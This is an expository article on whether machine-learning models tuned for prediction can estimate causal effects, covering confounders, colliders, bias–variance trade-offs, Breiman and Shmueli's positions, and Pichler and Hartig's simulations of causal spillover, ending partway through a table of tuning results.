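# Can flexible machine-learning models estimate effects, and how far apart are prediction and explanation?

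## Effects, predictions and flexible models

Neural networks, boosted trees and random forests are statistical models that learn the shape of a relationship from data, without needing a formula for it in advance. People mostly build them to predict things, such as the price of a house from its description or a patient's risk of death from the hospital record. Scientists and policymakers often want to know instead how much an outcome would change if somebody changed one variable while everything that variable does not cause stayed the same. That amount is the variable's effect, and a model can predict the outcome very well while getting the effect badly wrong.

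Some researchers hold that prediction and explanation need different models from the start. Others think a model tuned for prediction gives usable effect estimates, provided the analyst chooses its input variables on causal grounds. Still others use predictive models only for the intermediate steps of an estimator designed for the effect itself.

### What an effect is

To define the effect of smoking on lung cancer, let $A$ be 1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker, and let $Y$ be 1 if the person develops the disease. In the potential outcomes framework, which Jerzy Neyman devised for experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational data in 1974, every person has two outcomes: $Y(1)$ if they smoked and $Y(0)$ if they did not. The effect on that person is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody can observe it, since each person either smokes or doesn't, so researchers work with averages. The average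 treatment effect, $\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, is taken over the whole population, and the conditional average treatment effect, $\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$, is taken over people with characteristics $x$. The conditional version matters because a treatment that helps half the patients and harms the other half can have an average effect of zero (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges in Statistics*). For a cause that comes in amounts, such as cigarettes per day, the effect is a slope, the change in the expected outcome per extra unit.

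In a randomised experiment chance decides who gets the treatment, so a plain comparison of the two groups recovers the average effect. With observational data the analyst has to assume more. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, list the conditions. The treatment must mean the same thing for everyone who gets it, and one person's treatment must not alter another's outcome (vaccines break this, because they also protect the neighbours). Two more conditions do most of the work. Unconfoundedness requires that, among people with the same measured characteristics $L$, treatment is as good as random. Overlap requires that every kind of person has some chance of treatment and some chance of going without. If all of this holds, then

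$$\text{average effect} = \mathbb{E}_L\{\,\mathbb{E}(Y \mid A=1, L) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid A=0, L)\,\}.$$

This means comparing smokers with non-smokers within each level of $L$, then averaging the differences over the population. Suppose that 4% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers with a poor diet get lung cancer, compared with 3% and 1% of those with a good diet. Smoking adds two percentage points in either case. Suppose also that 80% of smokers eat poorly but only 20% of non-smokers do. The raw rates are then 3.8% and 1.2%, a gap of 2.6 points, and the extra 0.6 comes from diet. Adjusting for diet brings the estimate back to 2 points.

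Unconfoundedness is usually the weakest assumption. Researchers cannot test it from the data, however large the dataset, and Cinelli and colleagues say that one common way causal studies fail is through unjustified confidence that the data include every relevant confounder. Scientists accepted the causal link between smoking and cancer because several kinds of study pointed the same way, and even then the statistician R. A. Fisher remained sceptical.

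### Which variables to adjust for

A causal graph records which variables influence which. A simulated example from Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, contains all the cases that matter here. Writing "income" for what they call financial constraints, the arrows run like this:

- income → smoking → lung cancer
- income → diet → lung cancer
- smoking → lung volume ← lung cancer

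Income confounds the effect of smoking on cancer because it influences smoking and also influences cancer through diet. But a variable's role depends on the question. If the question were how income affects cancer, smoking and diet would both be mediators, the variables through which income has its effect. An analyst who held both fixed would find no effect of income, even though the graph includes one.

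Lung volume is a collider, a variable that the cause and the outcome both influence. Adjusting for it biases the estimated effect, as a toy example shows. Let a disease score be $Y = S + e$, where $S$ is smoking and $e$ is random noise, and let lost lung volume be $V = S + Y + u$, where $u$ is more noise. Both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The true effect of smoking is 1, and a regression of $Y$ on $S$ alone finds it. Adding $V$ to the regression halves the variance of the prediction error, but the best prediction of $Y$ becomes $V/2$, so the coefficient on smoking falls to zero. This happens because, among people who have lost the same amount of lung volume, those who smoke less tend to have a larger $e$, which offsets the effect of smoking.

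This happens with real data too. Several epidemiological studies found that smoking was associated with a *lower* risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication. *Regression and Causality* (2020) attributes this odd result to a collider among the adjustment variables.

The rule for choosing adjustment variables is the backdoor criterion, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A backdoor path is any path between the cause and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. The adjustment set must block every backdoor path and contain nothing that the cause influences, directly or indirectly. Adjusting for an intermediate link or a common cause on a path blocks that path. A collider blocks its path unless the analyst adjusts for it or for one of its effects. The smoking graph has one backdoor path, smoking ← income → diet → lung cancer, and adjusting for either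 income or diet blocks it. Pichler and Hartig treat income as unobserved, so they adjust for diet, and they leave out lung volume.

The rule conflicts with the common habit of controlling for every available variable. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, notes that confounders, mediators and colliders all meet the formal conditions for "omitted variable bias", but that only confounders belong in the regression when estimating a total effect.

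The graph has to come at least partly from outside the data. Wang and colleagues give the example of $A \to B \to C$, where $B$ is a mediator, and $A \leftarrow B \to C$, where $B$ is a confounder. Both graphs imply the same independence relations among the variables, so without further assumptions, no amount of observational data on the three can distinguish them.

### How the models are fitted

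Predictive models are relevant to effects because the formula for the average effect consists of conditional expectations, which predictive models are also trained to estimate. Under squared error, the best possible prediction of $Y$ from inputs $Z$ is $\mathbb{E}(Y \mid Z)$. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2025) describes the most direct method, which is to fit a model of the outcome on the treatment and the adjustment variables, predict everyone's outcome with the treatment and again without it, and average the difference. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the errors the fitted model makes.

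Penalised regression is the simplest of the four families, and it is not flexible by itself, since the analyst still specifies a linear formula. Ordinary regression chooses coefficients to minimise the sum of squared errors. Penalised regression minimises that sum plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the coefficients' size, which is the sum of their squares (ridge), the sum of their absolute values (lasso) or a mix of the two (elastic net). The penalty pulls coefficients towards zero, and the lasso sets some to exactly zero. With one standardised input and $n$ observations, ridge multiplies the ordinary estimate by $n/(n+\lambda)$, so with 100 observations and a $\lambda$ of 25, the estimate shrinks by a fifth.

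A random forest averages the predictions of many regression trees. To grow a tree, the algorithm tries every variable and cut point, keeps the split that most reduces the squared error, and repeats the search within each resulting group. In a wage example from the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), the first split separates college graduates, whose predicted wage is 20 dollars an hour, from everyone else, at 13 dollars. The next divides the graduates at 9.5 years of experience into groups with predicted wages of 17 and 24 dollars. Trees can capture interactions between variables that nobody specified in advance. A single deep tree is very noisy, so a forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data, with only a random subset of the variables allowed at each split so that the trees differ.

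Boosted trees also combine many trees, but in sequence. The procedure fits a shallow tree, subtracts a fraction of its predictions (the learning rate, often a tenth) from the outcomes, fits the next tree to what remains, and repeats this for perhaps hundreds of rounds. The final prediction is the sum of the scaled trees' predictions. Each tree is crude, but together they gradually reduce the error. With too many rounds, the trees begin to fit noise.

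A neural network learns which combinations of the raw inputs to use for prediction. With one hidden layer, the prediction is $\sum_m \beta_m\,\sigma(\alpha_m' Z)$. Each neuron applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, to a weighted sum of the raw inputs $Z$, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Deeper networks feed each layer's outputs into the next. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of data. Analysts limit overfitting with a penalty on the weights, with dropout (switching off a random share of neurons, perhaps one in ten, at each step), or with early stopping, which ends training once the error on data outside the training set starts to rise.

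All of these restraints are forms of regularisation, which flexible models need. According to *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, learning a function of ten variables to within an error of 0.1 takes about a trillion observations in the worst case, if all one knows is that the function's slopes are bounded. Far fewer are enough when the true function has a simpler structure, for instance when only a few of the variables matter. Flexible models succeed in practice to the extent that the true function has such a structure.

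### Tuning by cross-validation

The penalty $\lambda$, the number and depth of the trees, the learning rate and the number of layers are hyperparameters, settings that the analyst chooses before fitting. Forests work reasonably well with the default settings, while neural networks need a lot of tuning. The usual way to tune a model is cross-validation. The analyst splits the data into, for example, ten parts, fits the model on nine, measures the squared prediction error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The analyst then uses the settings with the lowest average error. In the wage example, a tree two levels deep had a lower average error than trees of one or three levels.

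Cross-validation works because the held-out rows contain real outcomes to check the predictions against. No row contains an effect, since that would require both potential outcomes for the same person. Analysts can therefore compute the error on the effect in a simulation, but on real data they have only proxies for it. So in practice people tune for prediction and hope that the estimated effect is accurate too.

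### Bias, variance and coverage

If we drew many samples from the same population and estimated the same effect in each, the bias would be the difference between the average estimate and the true effect, and the variance would measure how much the estimates scatter from sample to sample. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance. When the target is a new outcome rather than an effect, the error also includes irreducible noise. Regularisation adds some bias to reduce the variance, which often lowers the mean squared error, especially in small samples.

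A confidence interval is a range that the analyst computes from the data and reports with the estimate. Its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the range contains the true value, and a 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

A model can lower the mean squared error of an estimate and still reduce the coverage of its confidence intervals. Suppose the true effect is 2.5, and ordinary regression estimates it without bias and with a standard deviation of 1, so its mean squared error is 1. Shrinking every estimate by a fifth lowers the average estimate to 2.0 and the standard deviation to 0.8, which gives a mean squared error of $0.5^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.89$. But the standard interval of 1.96 standard deviations on each side now contains 2.5 in only about 90% of samples instead of 95%, because the intervals are centred on 2.0 on average. With stronger shrinkage and a larger effect, the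 shortfall gets much worse. The survey *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019), by Susan Athey and Guido Imbens, makes the general point with kernel regression, an older smoothing method. The setting that minimises the expected squared error leaves a bias that invalidates the usual confidence intervals, and removing that bias increases the variance.

### Three meanings of "explanation"

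"Explanation" can mean estimating an effect, such as how many percentage points smoking adds to the risk of lung cancer, or understanding a mechanism, such as the steps by which smoke leads to a tumour. A trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Similarly, as Wang and colleagues note, the potential outcomes framework compares outcomes under different treatments without specifying how the rest of the system generates them. Structural equation models, which have an equation for every variable, come closer to describing a mechanism.

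The remaining meaning of explanation is having a model that people can read. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz analyse the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which forces a choice between opaque models that predict well and readable ones that predict less well. They argue that in well-specified applications, scientific grounds alone are often enough to make the choice clear. In that debate, accuracy means low prediction error on held-out data, and interpretability mostly means that a person can follow how the model works, as they can with a short linear formula or a small tree.

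Here, explanation means estimating an effect correctly, whereas the accuracy-versus-interpretability trade-off is about how easy a model is to read. The toy regression that included lost lung volume has two coefficients that are easy to read, but its estimate of smoking's effect is wrongly zero. A neural network with thousands of unreadable weights might get that effect nearly right if its inputs were smoking and diet.

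## The case that prediction and explanation need different models

The regression that included lost lung volume predicted the disease score well but got the effect of smoking wrong. Many statisticians and epidemiologists conclude from cases like this that prediction and explanation are separate tasks, and that a researcher has to decide which one a model is for before building it.

In contrast, an influential view in the philosophy of science was that explanations and predictions have the same logical form. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as a deductive argument from general laws and particular facts to the event. For example, metals expand when heated, and somebody heated this metal rod, so it grew longer. The same argument made before the event is a prediction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Gustav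 Hempel (1905—1997)*, Hempel saw only a pragmatic difference between the two, in that people who explain already take the conclusion as true, while people who predict are trying to make a case for it.

Suchting (1967) separates this "symmetry thesis" into two claims, that a good explanation could have served as a prediction and that a good prediction could serve as an explanation. Both claims face difficult cases. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) mentions Darwin's theory of evolution, which explains a great deal although its predictive accuracy is hard to measure, and Ptolemy's astronomy, which sailors used for navigation long after astronomers had shown the theory behind it to be wrong.

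By 2009, philosophers had mostly left prediction out of their accounts of explanation for forty years. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas thinks this omission weakened those accounts. Douglas describes explanation as a mental tool that helps people arrive at new predictions, but does not want to revive the symmetry thesis. This view gives prediction a role in explanation without implying that a successful prediction is itself an explanation.

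### Two ways of building a model

Shmueli brings the dispute into statistics, defining explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as applying a model or algorithm to data to predict new observations. Explanatory modellers start from a causal theory, test it on past data, and try above all to avoid bias. Predictive modellers need only associations, let the data determine the form of the model, try to predict future cases, and accept some bias if the variance falls by more. Shmueli argues that these differences affect every step, from collecting the data to reporting the results.

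A variable can belong in a predictive model but not in an explanatory one. Shmueli describes a study of what determines the final price in 461 eBay coin auctions. The researchers left out the number of bids, although it probably affects the price, because it depends on the bidders' own choices. That dependence is not a problem for forecasting the price halfway through an auction, when the number of bids so far is a useful input. A forecast made before the auction opens cannot include the number of bids because it does not exist yet.

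Another of Shmueli's examples is the contest in which Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in its predictions of film ratings. One leading team found that knowing which films a person had rated improved its predictions, whatever the ratings were, but that adding attributes of the films, such as actors and directors, did not improve its best models. A researcher trying to explain people's taste in films would almost certainly need those attributes.

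Shmueli argues that neural networks are ill-suited to explanation because nobody can link them to a causal theory. Shmueli also lists ridge regression, random forests and boosting as very useful for prediction but not for explanation, because of how they trade bias against variance. The second objection is stronger. Bias in the fitted relationship will bias the estimated effect, whereas weights nobody can interpret do not rule out a good estimate.

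Shmueli wants authors to report both the explanatory and the predictive power of their models, since every model has some of each. A predictive model can also serve as a benchmark for an explanatory one. If the explanatory model predicts far worse, the theory behind it can probably be improved a lot.

Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, is often cited alongside Shmueli in this debate, but the two disagree about which models to use for explanation. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% assumed that a particular formula plus random noise had generated the data, and drew conclusions from the formula's estimated parameters. The other 2% treated the process that generated the data as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well.

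Breiman objected that most statisticians drew conclusions about their formula, which might describe nature poorly. In one study, a statistician regressed the salaries of university staff on gender and 25 measures of academic performance and found a significant coefficient on gender. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Nobody had asked whether a linear formula suited the data, and the usual checks might not have revealed a poor fit. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He preferred to judge models on held-out data, and advised people to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". He thought algorithmic models could give more reliable information about nature than formulas do, whereas Shmueli would not use algorithmic models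 for explanation.

### Variables that predict without causing anything

The simplest argument for separate models is that a variable can predict an outcome well without causing it. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with blood clots in cancer patients. A doctor might want to predict which patients are most likely to develop a clot, or to estimate how much chemotherapy raises the risk.

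For the predictive question, a research group used an automatic procedure to cut twenty candidate variables to two: the site of the tumour and the concentration of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only once the clotting system is active. D-dimer is useful for prediction because it is a sign of clotting, but it does not cause clots, so there is no reason to expect that lowering it would prevent them.

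For the causal question, Arnold and colleagues draw a graph and adjust for the confounders, which are age, sex, tumour site and tumour size. They leave out platelet count because it is a mediator. Adding chemotherapy to the two-variable predictive model would still give a confounded estimate of its effect, because that model lacks tumour size.

Other useful predictors are even further from being causes. Shmueli notes that gaps in a company's financial statements can help predict fraud. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, adds that one variable may contribute more to a prediction than another only because researchers measured it with less error. He also notes that including a collider can improve predictions while distorting the estimated effect, as lung volume did.

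More data does not solve this problem, because a regression that includes a collider converges on the wrong effect as the sample grows, even as its predictions improve. But the error comes from the choice of inputs, and an analyst can use a causal graph to choose inputs for a neural network just as well as for a linear regression. Simulations of simpler models in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation* (Scholz and Bürkner, 2022) support this view. Predictive accuracy was a safe guide to explanation only among models sufficiently consistent with the true causal structure.

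### How often researchers confuse the two aims

Medical researchers often mix up prediction and explanation. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields and found that 46 (26%) confused the two aims. In 25 of the 127 studies with a causal aim, researchers chose adjustment variables by how well they predicted the outcome. In 14 of the 47 with a predictive aim, they interpreted the predictors as causes. In one study, researchers developing a dementia risk score concluded that a higher body mass index was somewhat protective, which could lead readers to think that obesity is good for them.

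The share was much higher in a narrower review. Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, looked at 40 cohort studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis and found that 32 (80%) conflated the two. Thirty had a predictive question or predictive methods, and 19 of those proposed interventions on the predictors. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Ramspek and colleagues sampled the top-ranked journals in each field, while Romo and colleagues took every eligible article on one topic. Romo and colleagues also describe how causal misreadings of predictive studies contributed to the belief that smoking protects people against coronavirus infection, which led to unproductive research on nicotine.

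"Risk factor" can mean either a cause or a predictor, which is part of the trouble. Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, reviewed 66 risk-factor articles from the *Lancet*, *BMJ* and *JAMA* families of journals and classed 58 as explanatory. Thirteen of these used stepwise selection, which adds or drops variables by statistical criteria without considering causal structure. Only three of the 58 presented a graph of the assumed causes.

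The opposite mistake, treating an association as a prediction, is also common. According to *Association Is Not Prediction* (Stangroome and Perkin, 2025), only 17% of allergy papers that claimed to predict something reported sensitivity and specificity, the basic measures of how often a test is right.

These reviews are good evidence that the distinction matters in practice, but they count studies that confused prediction with explanation and do not measure how wrong the resulting estimates were. They also provide little evidence about flexible models in particular, since researchers using ordinary regression confuse the two as well.

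### Equally accurate models that disagree

Breiman gave another argument for separate models, although it is in some tension with his own advice. Many different models often have nearly the same error, yet they can imply very different explanations of the data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses describe the same incident very differently.

An analyst choosing the best regression with five inputs out of thirty has about 140,000 candidates, and many will usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman sketches three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Models with similar error can also differ when they use the same inputs. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting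 weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Del Giudice gives an example of researchers overlooking this. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier to tell male from female brains using the same grey matter measurements. All five were right 86–90% of the time, but they differed substantially in which brain regions mattered most. The researchers took these differences as evidence against distinct male and female brain types. Del Giudice replies that equally accurate classifiers can be expected to rely on different regions whether or not such types exist, so the differences could not show whether they do. After reading an early draft of Del Giudice's article, the researchers partly revised their approach in the published version of their paper.

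How much this matters for estimating effects depends on what the models disagree about. The brain studies ranked regions by their contribution to the predictions, not by how much an outcome would change if one variable changed. Choosing the inputs on causal grounds rules out disagreements that come from swapping variables, but not those among Breiman's 32 networks. Breiman's remedy was to average many competing models, as a random forest does. In a study of toxic chemicals, an average of many four-variable regressions was more accurate and more stable than a single one. Averaging reduces the scatter between models but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

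### When the wrong model predicts better than the true one

A false model can even predict better than the true one, and the reason has nothing to do with colliders or confused aims. Let the truth be

$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Standardise $x_1$ and $x_2$, let their correlation be $r$, and suppose that an analyst has $n$ observations. The analyst can fit the full model, which is correct, or a short model that leaves out $x_2$. Both then have to predict new outcomes at the same values of the inputs.

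The full model has no bias. Estimating a coefficient adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the average squared prediction error, so with two coefficients the expected error is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The short model has only one coefficient to estimate, but it is biased. Because $x_1$ partly stands in for $x_2$, the coefficient on $x_1$ tends towards $b_1 + rb_2$ instead of $b_1$. The part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ cannot stand in for is $x_2 - rx_1$, which has variance $1-r^2$. The expected error is therefore

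$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-r^2)b_2^2.$$

Comparing the two expressions, the short model predicts better when

$$n(1-r^2)b_2^2 < \sigma^2.$$

When $n = 100$, $r = 0.9$, $b_2 = 0.2$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the left-hand side is $100 \times 0.19 \times 0.04 = 0.76$. This is below 1, so the short model predicts better, even though it overstates $b_1$ by $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ on average.

Shmueli's appendix gives the general condition for dropping any number of variables. The smaller model is more likely to predict better when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the inputs are highly correlated or the sample is small. Its advantage in the example is tiny, with an expected error of 1.0176 against 1.0200 for the larger model. In a test on 100 new outcomes, chance would shift the difference between the two models by around ten times that much, so either could easily come out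 ahead.

Regularisation can also make a false model predict better. Del Giudice points out that the lasso assumes most effects are zero, and that this assumption often improves prediction even when it is false. One brain study used a classifier with a similar assumption, reached 97% accuracy, and reported that only scattered regions differed between the sexes. This sparse pattern may partly reflect the assumption. Del Giudice accepts that models with more parameters than observations, including some neural networks, can have low bias and still predict well, and that the main difficulty is then understanding them.

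There is a good reply to the two-variable argument, which is that the short model also estimates $b_1$ more accurately. Its estimate has a bias of $rb_2$ and a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The full model's estimate has no bias, but its variance is $\sigma^2/[n(1-r^2)]$, because the data contain little information for separating two highly correlated inputs. The short model therefore has the smaller mean squared error when

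$$r^2b_2^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} < \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-r^2)}.$$

Subtracting $\sigma^2/n$ from both sides and dividing by $r^2$ gives $n(1-r^2)b_2^2 < \sigma^2$ again, so the model that predicts better also has the smaller error for $b_1$.

| | Full model | Short model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction error | 1.0200 | 1.0176 |
| Bias of the estimate of $b_1$ | 0 | 0.18 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.23 | 0.10 |
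| Root mean squared error | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 95% | about 56% |

The agreement is exact because only one variable is in question. Suppose the full model also contains a third input, $x_3$, unrelated to the outcome and to the other inputs, and the analyst must keep or drop $x_2$ and $x_3$ together. The short model then has two fewer coefficients to estimate, so it predicts better whenever $n(1-r^2)b_2^2$ is below $2\sigma^2$, but it estimates $b_1$ better only when that quantity is below $\sigma^2$. With $b_2 = 0.28$ the quantity is 1.49, so the short model predicts better, but its root mean squared error for $b_1$ is 0.27, compared with 0.23 for the full model. An analyst who could drop $x_3$ alone would avoid the problem.

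Even when the short model predicts better and estimates $b_1$ more accurately, its confidence interval contains the true $b_1$ too rarely. The interval extends about 0.20 on either side of an estimate that is 0.18 too high on average, so it contains $b_1$ in only about 56% of samples. The full model's interval extends 0.45 on either side and has the correct coverage. As the sample grows to 131 observations, the short model's coverage falls to 46%, because its interval narrows while the bias stays the same. The short model still has the lower expected prediction error at that size, but the full model predicts better from 132 observations on. The loss of coverage depends heavily on the correlation $r$ between the inputs. If $r$ were 0.5, the short model's coverage would be about 91% at the point where the two models predict equally well.

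## The case that the gap is small once the variables are chosen causally

Most of the errors in the examples so far came from an analyst including a collider or an automatic procedure dropping a confounder. The ecologists Pichler and Hartig asked how much of the gap between prediction and explanation remains once the inputs are right. They propose choosing the inputs by the backdoor criterion, training a flexible model on them to predict the outcome, and estimating the effects from the trained model. Some error remained in their simulations, because regularisation moves effects between correlated variables and because the settings that predict best are not exactly the ones that estimate effects best. They judge this error small compared with the error from choosing the wrong variables.

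### Reading an effect off a trained model

A linear regression reports an effect as a coefficient. A forest or a neural network has no such coefficient, so Pichler and Hartig compute the slope of its predictions instead. Let $\hat f$ be the fitted model and $x_k$ the variable of interest. To approximate the slope at observation $i$, they raise $x_k$ by a small amount $h$, leave the other inputs alone, and run the model again:

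$$CE_{ik} = \frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_k} \approx \frac{\hat f(x_{i1},\dots,x_{ik}+h,\dots) - \hat f(x_{i1},\dots,x_{ik},\dots)}{h}.$$

The average conditional effect is the mean of these slopes over the $N$ observations,

$$ACE_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} CE_{ik}.$$

The finite step matters for trees because a forest's prediction is a step function. Its exact slope is zero almost everywhere, so only a finite change in the input picks up the jumps.

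If the true relationship is linear, the average conditional effect approaches the regression coefficient as the sample grows. If it is curved, the average conditional effect depends on where the observations lie. Pichler and Hartig simulate an outcome that rises by 2 per unit of $x$ while $x$ is below 2 and stays flat above that. A neural network's average conditional effect was 1.95. When they weighted each observation by the inverse of the estimated density of $x$, so that sparse regions counted for more, it fell to 1.48, the same as the slope from a linear regression. They recommend the weighted version for curved relationships. But the unweighted average is still useful because it estimates how much the average outcome would change if everybody's $x$ rose slightly. The weighted one averages over the range of $x$, however few people are in parts of it. Its agreement with the linear regression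 is a weak reason to prefer it, because the regression gets the shape of the relationship wrong.

The slope has a causal meaning only if the other inputs are the right ones. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie start from the partial dependence plot, a common way to show how a model's predictions respond to one variable. It plots $\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x_1, X_2)]$, the average prediction when everyone has $x_1$ and keeps their own values of the other inputs $X_2$. Backdoor adjustment computes $\mathbb{E}\{\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X_1 = x_1, X_2)\}$, which is the same formula with the true conditional expectation in place of $\hat f$. So the plot shows a causal effect if the model predicts well and $X_2$ satisfies the backdoor criterion. Zhao and Hastie therefore ask for a good predictive model, a causal diagram and a suitable way to visualise the result. When the variable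 of interest doesn't interact with the others, the average conditional effect is the average slope of this plot.

The Regensburg group has since built the calculation into *cito*, an R package for neural networks that can add bootstrapped intervals (Amesöder, Hartig and Pichler, 2024). According to *conditionalEffects example*, a script included in the package, the function does not support categorical variables. For a yes-or-no treatment such as smoking, the analyst would instead average the difference between the predictions with and without it.

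### How effects move between correlated variables

Pichler and Hartig use the term causal spillover for a model crediting part of one variable's effect to another variable correlated with it. A small example shows why this is so easy. Take two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, of which only $x_1$ affects the outcome, with an effect of 1. The effect can be rewritten in terms of the sum and the difference of the inputs:

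$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The sum has variance 3.8 and the difference has variance 0.2. The data therefore contain a lot of information about the combined effect of the two variables and little about how to divide it between them. A model that gets the division wrong still predicts almost as well as the true model.

A ridge penalty exploits this. With $\lambda$ equal to a tenth of the sample size, and a large sample, ridge regression keeps 95% of the sum component and only 50% of the difference component. The estimated effects are

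$$0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.475 - 0.25 = 0.225,$$

when the true ones are 1 and 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, as in Pichler and Hartig's simulations, the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains falls only from 91.7% to 90.4%. The lasso makes a different error here. It leaves $x_2$ at exactly zero and just shrinks $x_1$.

Early stopping has nearly the same effect as the ridge penalty. Suppose an analyst fits the same two coefficients by gradient descent, in small steps from zero. The sum component then moves towards its correct value 19 times as fast as the difference component, because its variance is 19 times as large. When training has recovered 95% of the sum, it has recovered only 15% of the difference, and the estimates are 0.55 and 0.40. At that point the predictions already explain 88% of the variance.

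Pichler and Hartig saw this pattern in real neural networks with three hidden layers of either 50 or 500 units. Both estimates began near zero and reached 1 and 0 with continued training. The networks needed far more steps to separate the two effects than to reach a reasonable prediction error, so an analyst who stops training when the held-out error flattens may stop before the network has separated the effects. Pichler and Hartig suggest that this habit could account for some of the "simplicity bias" that other researchers have reported in neural networks. With enough training, unregularised networks showed no spillover at a correlation of 0.9, but at 0.99 they separated the effects less well than ordinary regression did. Dropout, which acts much like a penalty on the weights, also made the separation worse.

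Random forests also mix effects because they consider only a random subset of the variables at each split. If the subset is two out of five, then in three splits out of ten $x_2$ is available and $x_1$ is not, and the algorithm will often split on $x_2$ as the closest substitute. Averaging hundreds of trees does not remove the problem, because it occurs in every tree. Pichler and Hartig attribute the strong spillover they found in forests to this.

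Boosted trees also have the opposite tendency, which Pichler and Hartig call causal greediness. A tree always splits on the variable that reduces the error most, so the stronger of two correlated causes can absorb the effect of the weaker one. Whether later rounds correct this depends on the type of model fitted in each round. Suppose the truth is $y = x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the correlation is again 0.9, and each round fits a straight line in whichever single variable helps most. Round one gives $x_1$ a coefficient of $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.45$, which explains 98% of the explainable variance while the coefficient of $x_2$ is still zero. Round two gives $x_2$ a coefficient of 0.095, and round three lowers the coefficient of $x_1$ by 0.086. Each further pair of rounds removes 19% of the remaining error in the coefficients, so it takes about 40 rounds to get both within 0.01 of the truth.

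Pichler and Hartig observed the same slow exchange when they boosted linear models, and the final estimates were unbiased. Boosting trees with a plain implementation produced both spillover and greediness, while XGBoost, the modern implementation in their main simulations, produced only spillover. They speculate that features borrowed from random forests, such as averaging, make predictions more stable but cause some spillover.

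### What the simulations found

Pichler and Hartig's large-sample simulation has five inputs, of which $x_1$ and $x_3$ have an effect of 1 and the others have none. In one version the inputs are independent, and in the other $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9. They drew 1,000 observations and fitted five models: a random forest of 100 trees, 140 boosted trees, a neural network with three hidden layers of 50 units, an elastic net and an ordinary regression. They repeated this 100 times.

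The neural network came closest to the ordinary regression, which is unbiased here. Boosted trees had a fairly low bias, and the forest had strong spillover. Even when the inputs were independent, forests and boosted trees had some bias, and single regression trees pulled effects towards zero. In a separate test, the outcome depended on the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the models had to learn this from the data. The network had the lowest bias of the flexible models, but a linear regression given every possible product as an input had none. In *Inductive bias in Machine Learning Models*, a later workshop abstract on this work, Pichler and Hartig put more weight on the choice of algorithm, which they call crucial, but still rank neural networks and boosted trees above random forests for separating correlated effects.

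Effects are easier to estimate from large samples. The data-poor simulation has 100 weakly correlated inputs and 50, 100 or 600 observations. The effect of interest is 1, a second variable has no effect, and the effects of the other 98 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 50 observations, ordinary regression has no unique solution. To see how tuning affects the models' errors, Pichler and Hartig drew 1,000 random combinations of hyperparameters, fitted the models to 20 simulated data sets with each combination, and recorded the error in the predictions and in the estimated effects. They also ran this search with 2,000 observations. They then fitted a random forest to the results to find which settings would minimise each kind of error.

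| Setting | 50 observations, best for prediction | 50 observations, best for the effect | 600 observations, best for prediction | 600 observations, best for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, penalty | 0.286 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Boosted trees, learning rate | 0.072 | 0.252 | 0.245 | 0.393 |
| Boosted trees, maximum depth | 2 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Random forest, share of variables at each split | 13% | 14% | 79% | 46% |
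| Neural network, hidden layers | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Neural network, penalty | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.002 |

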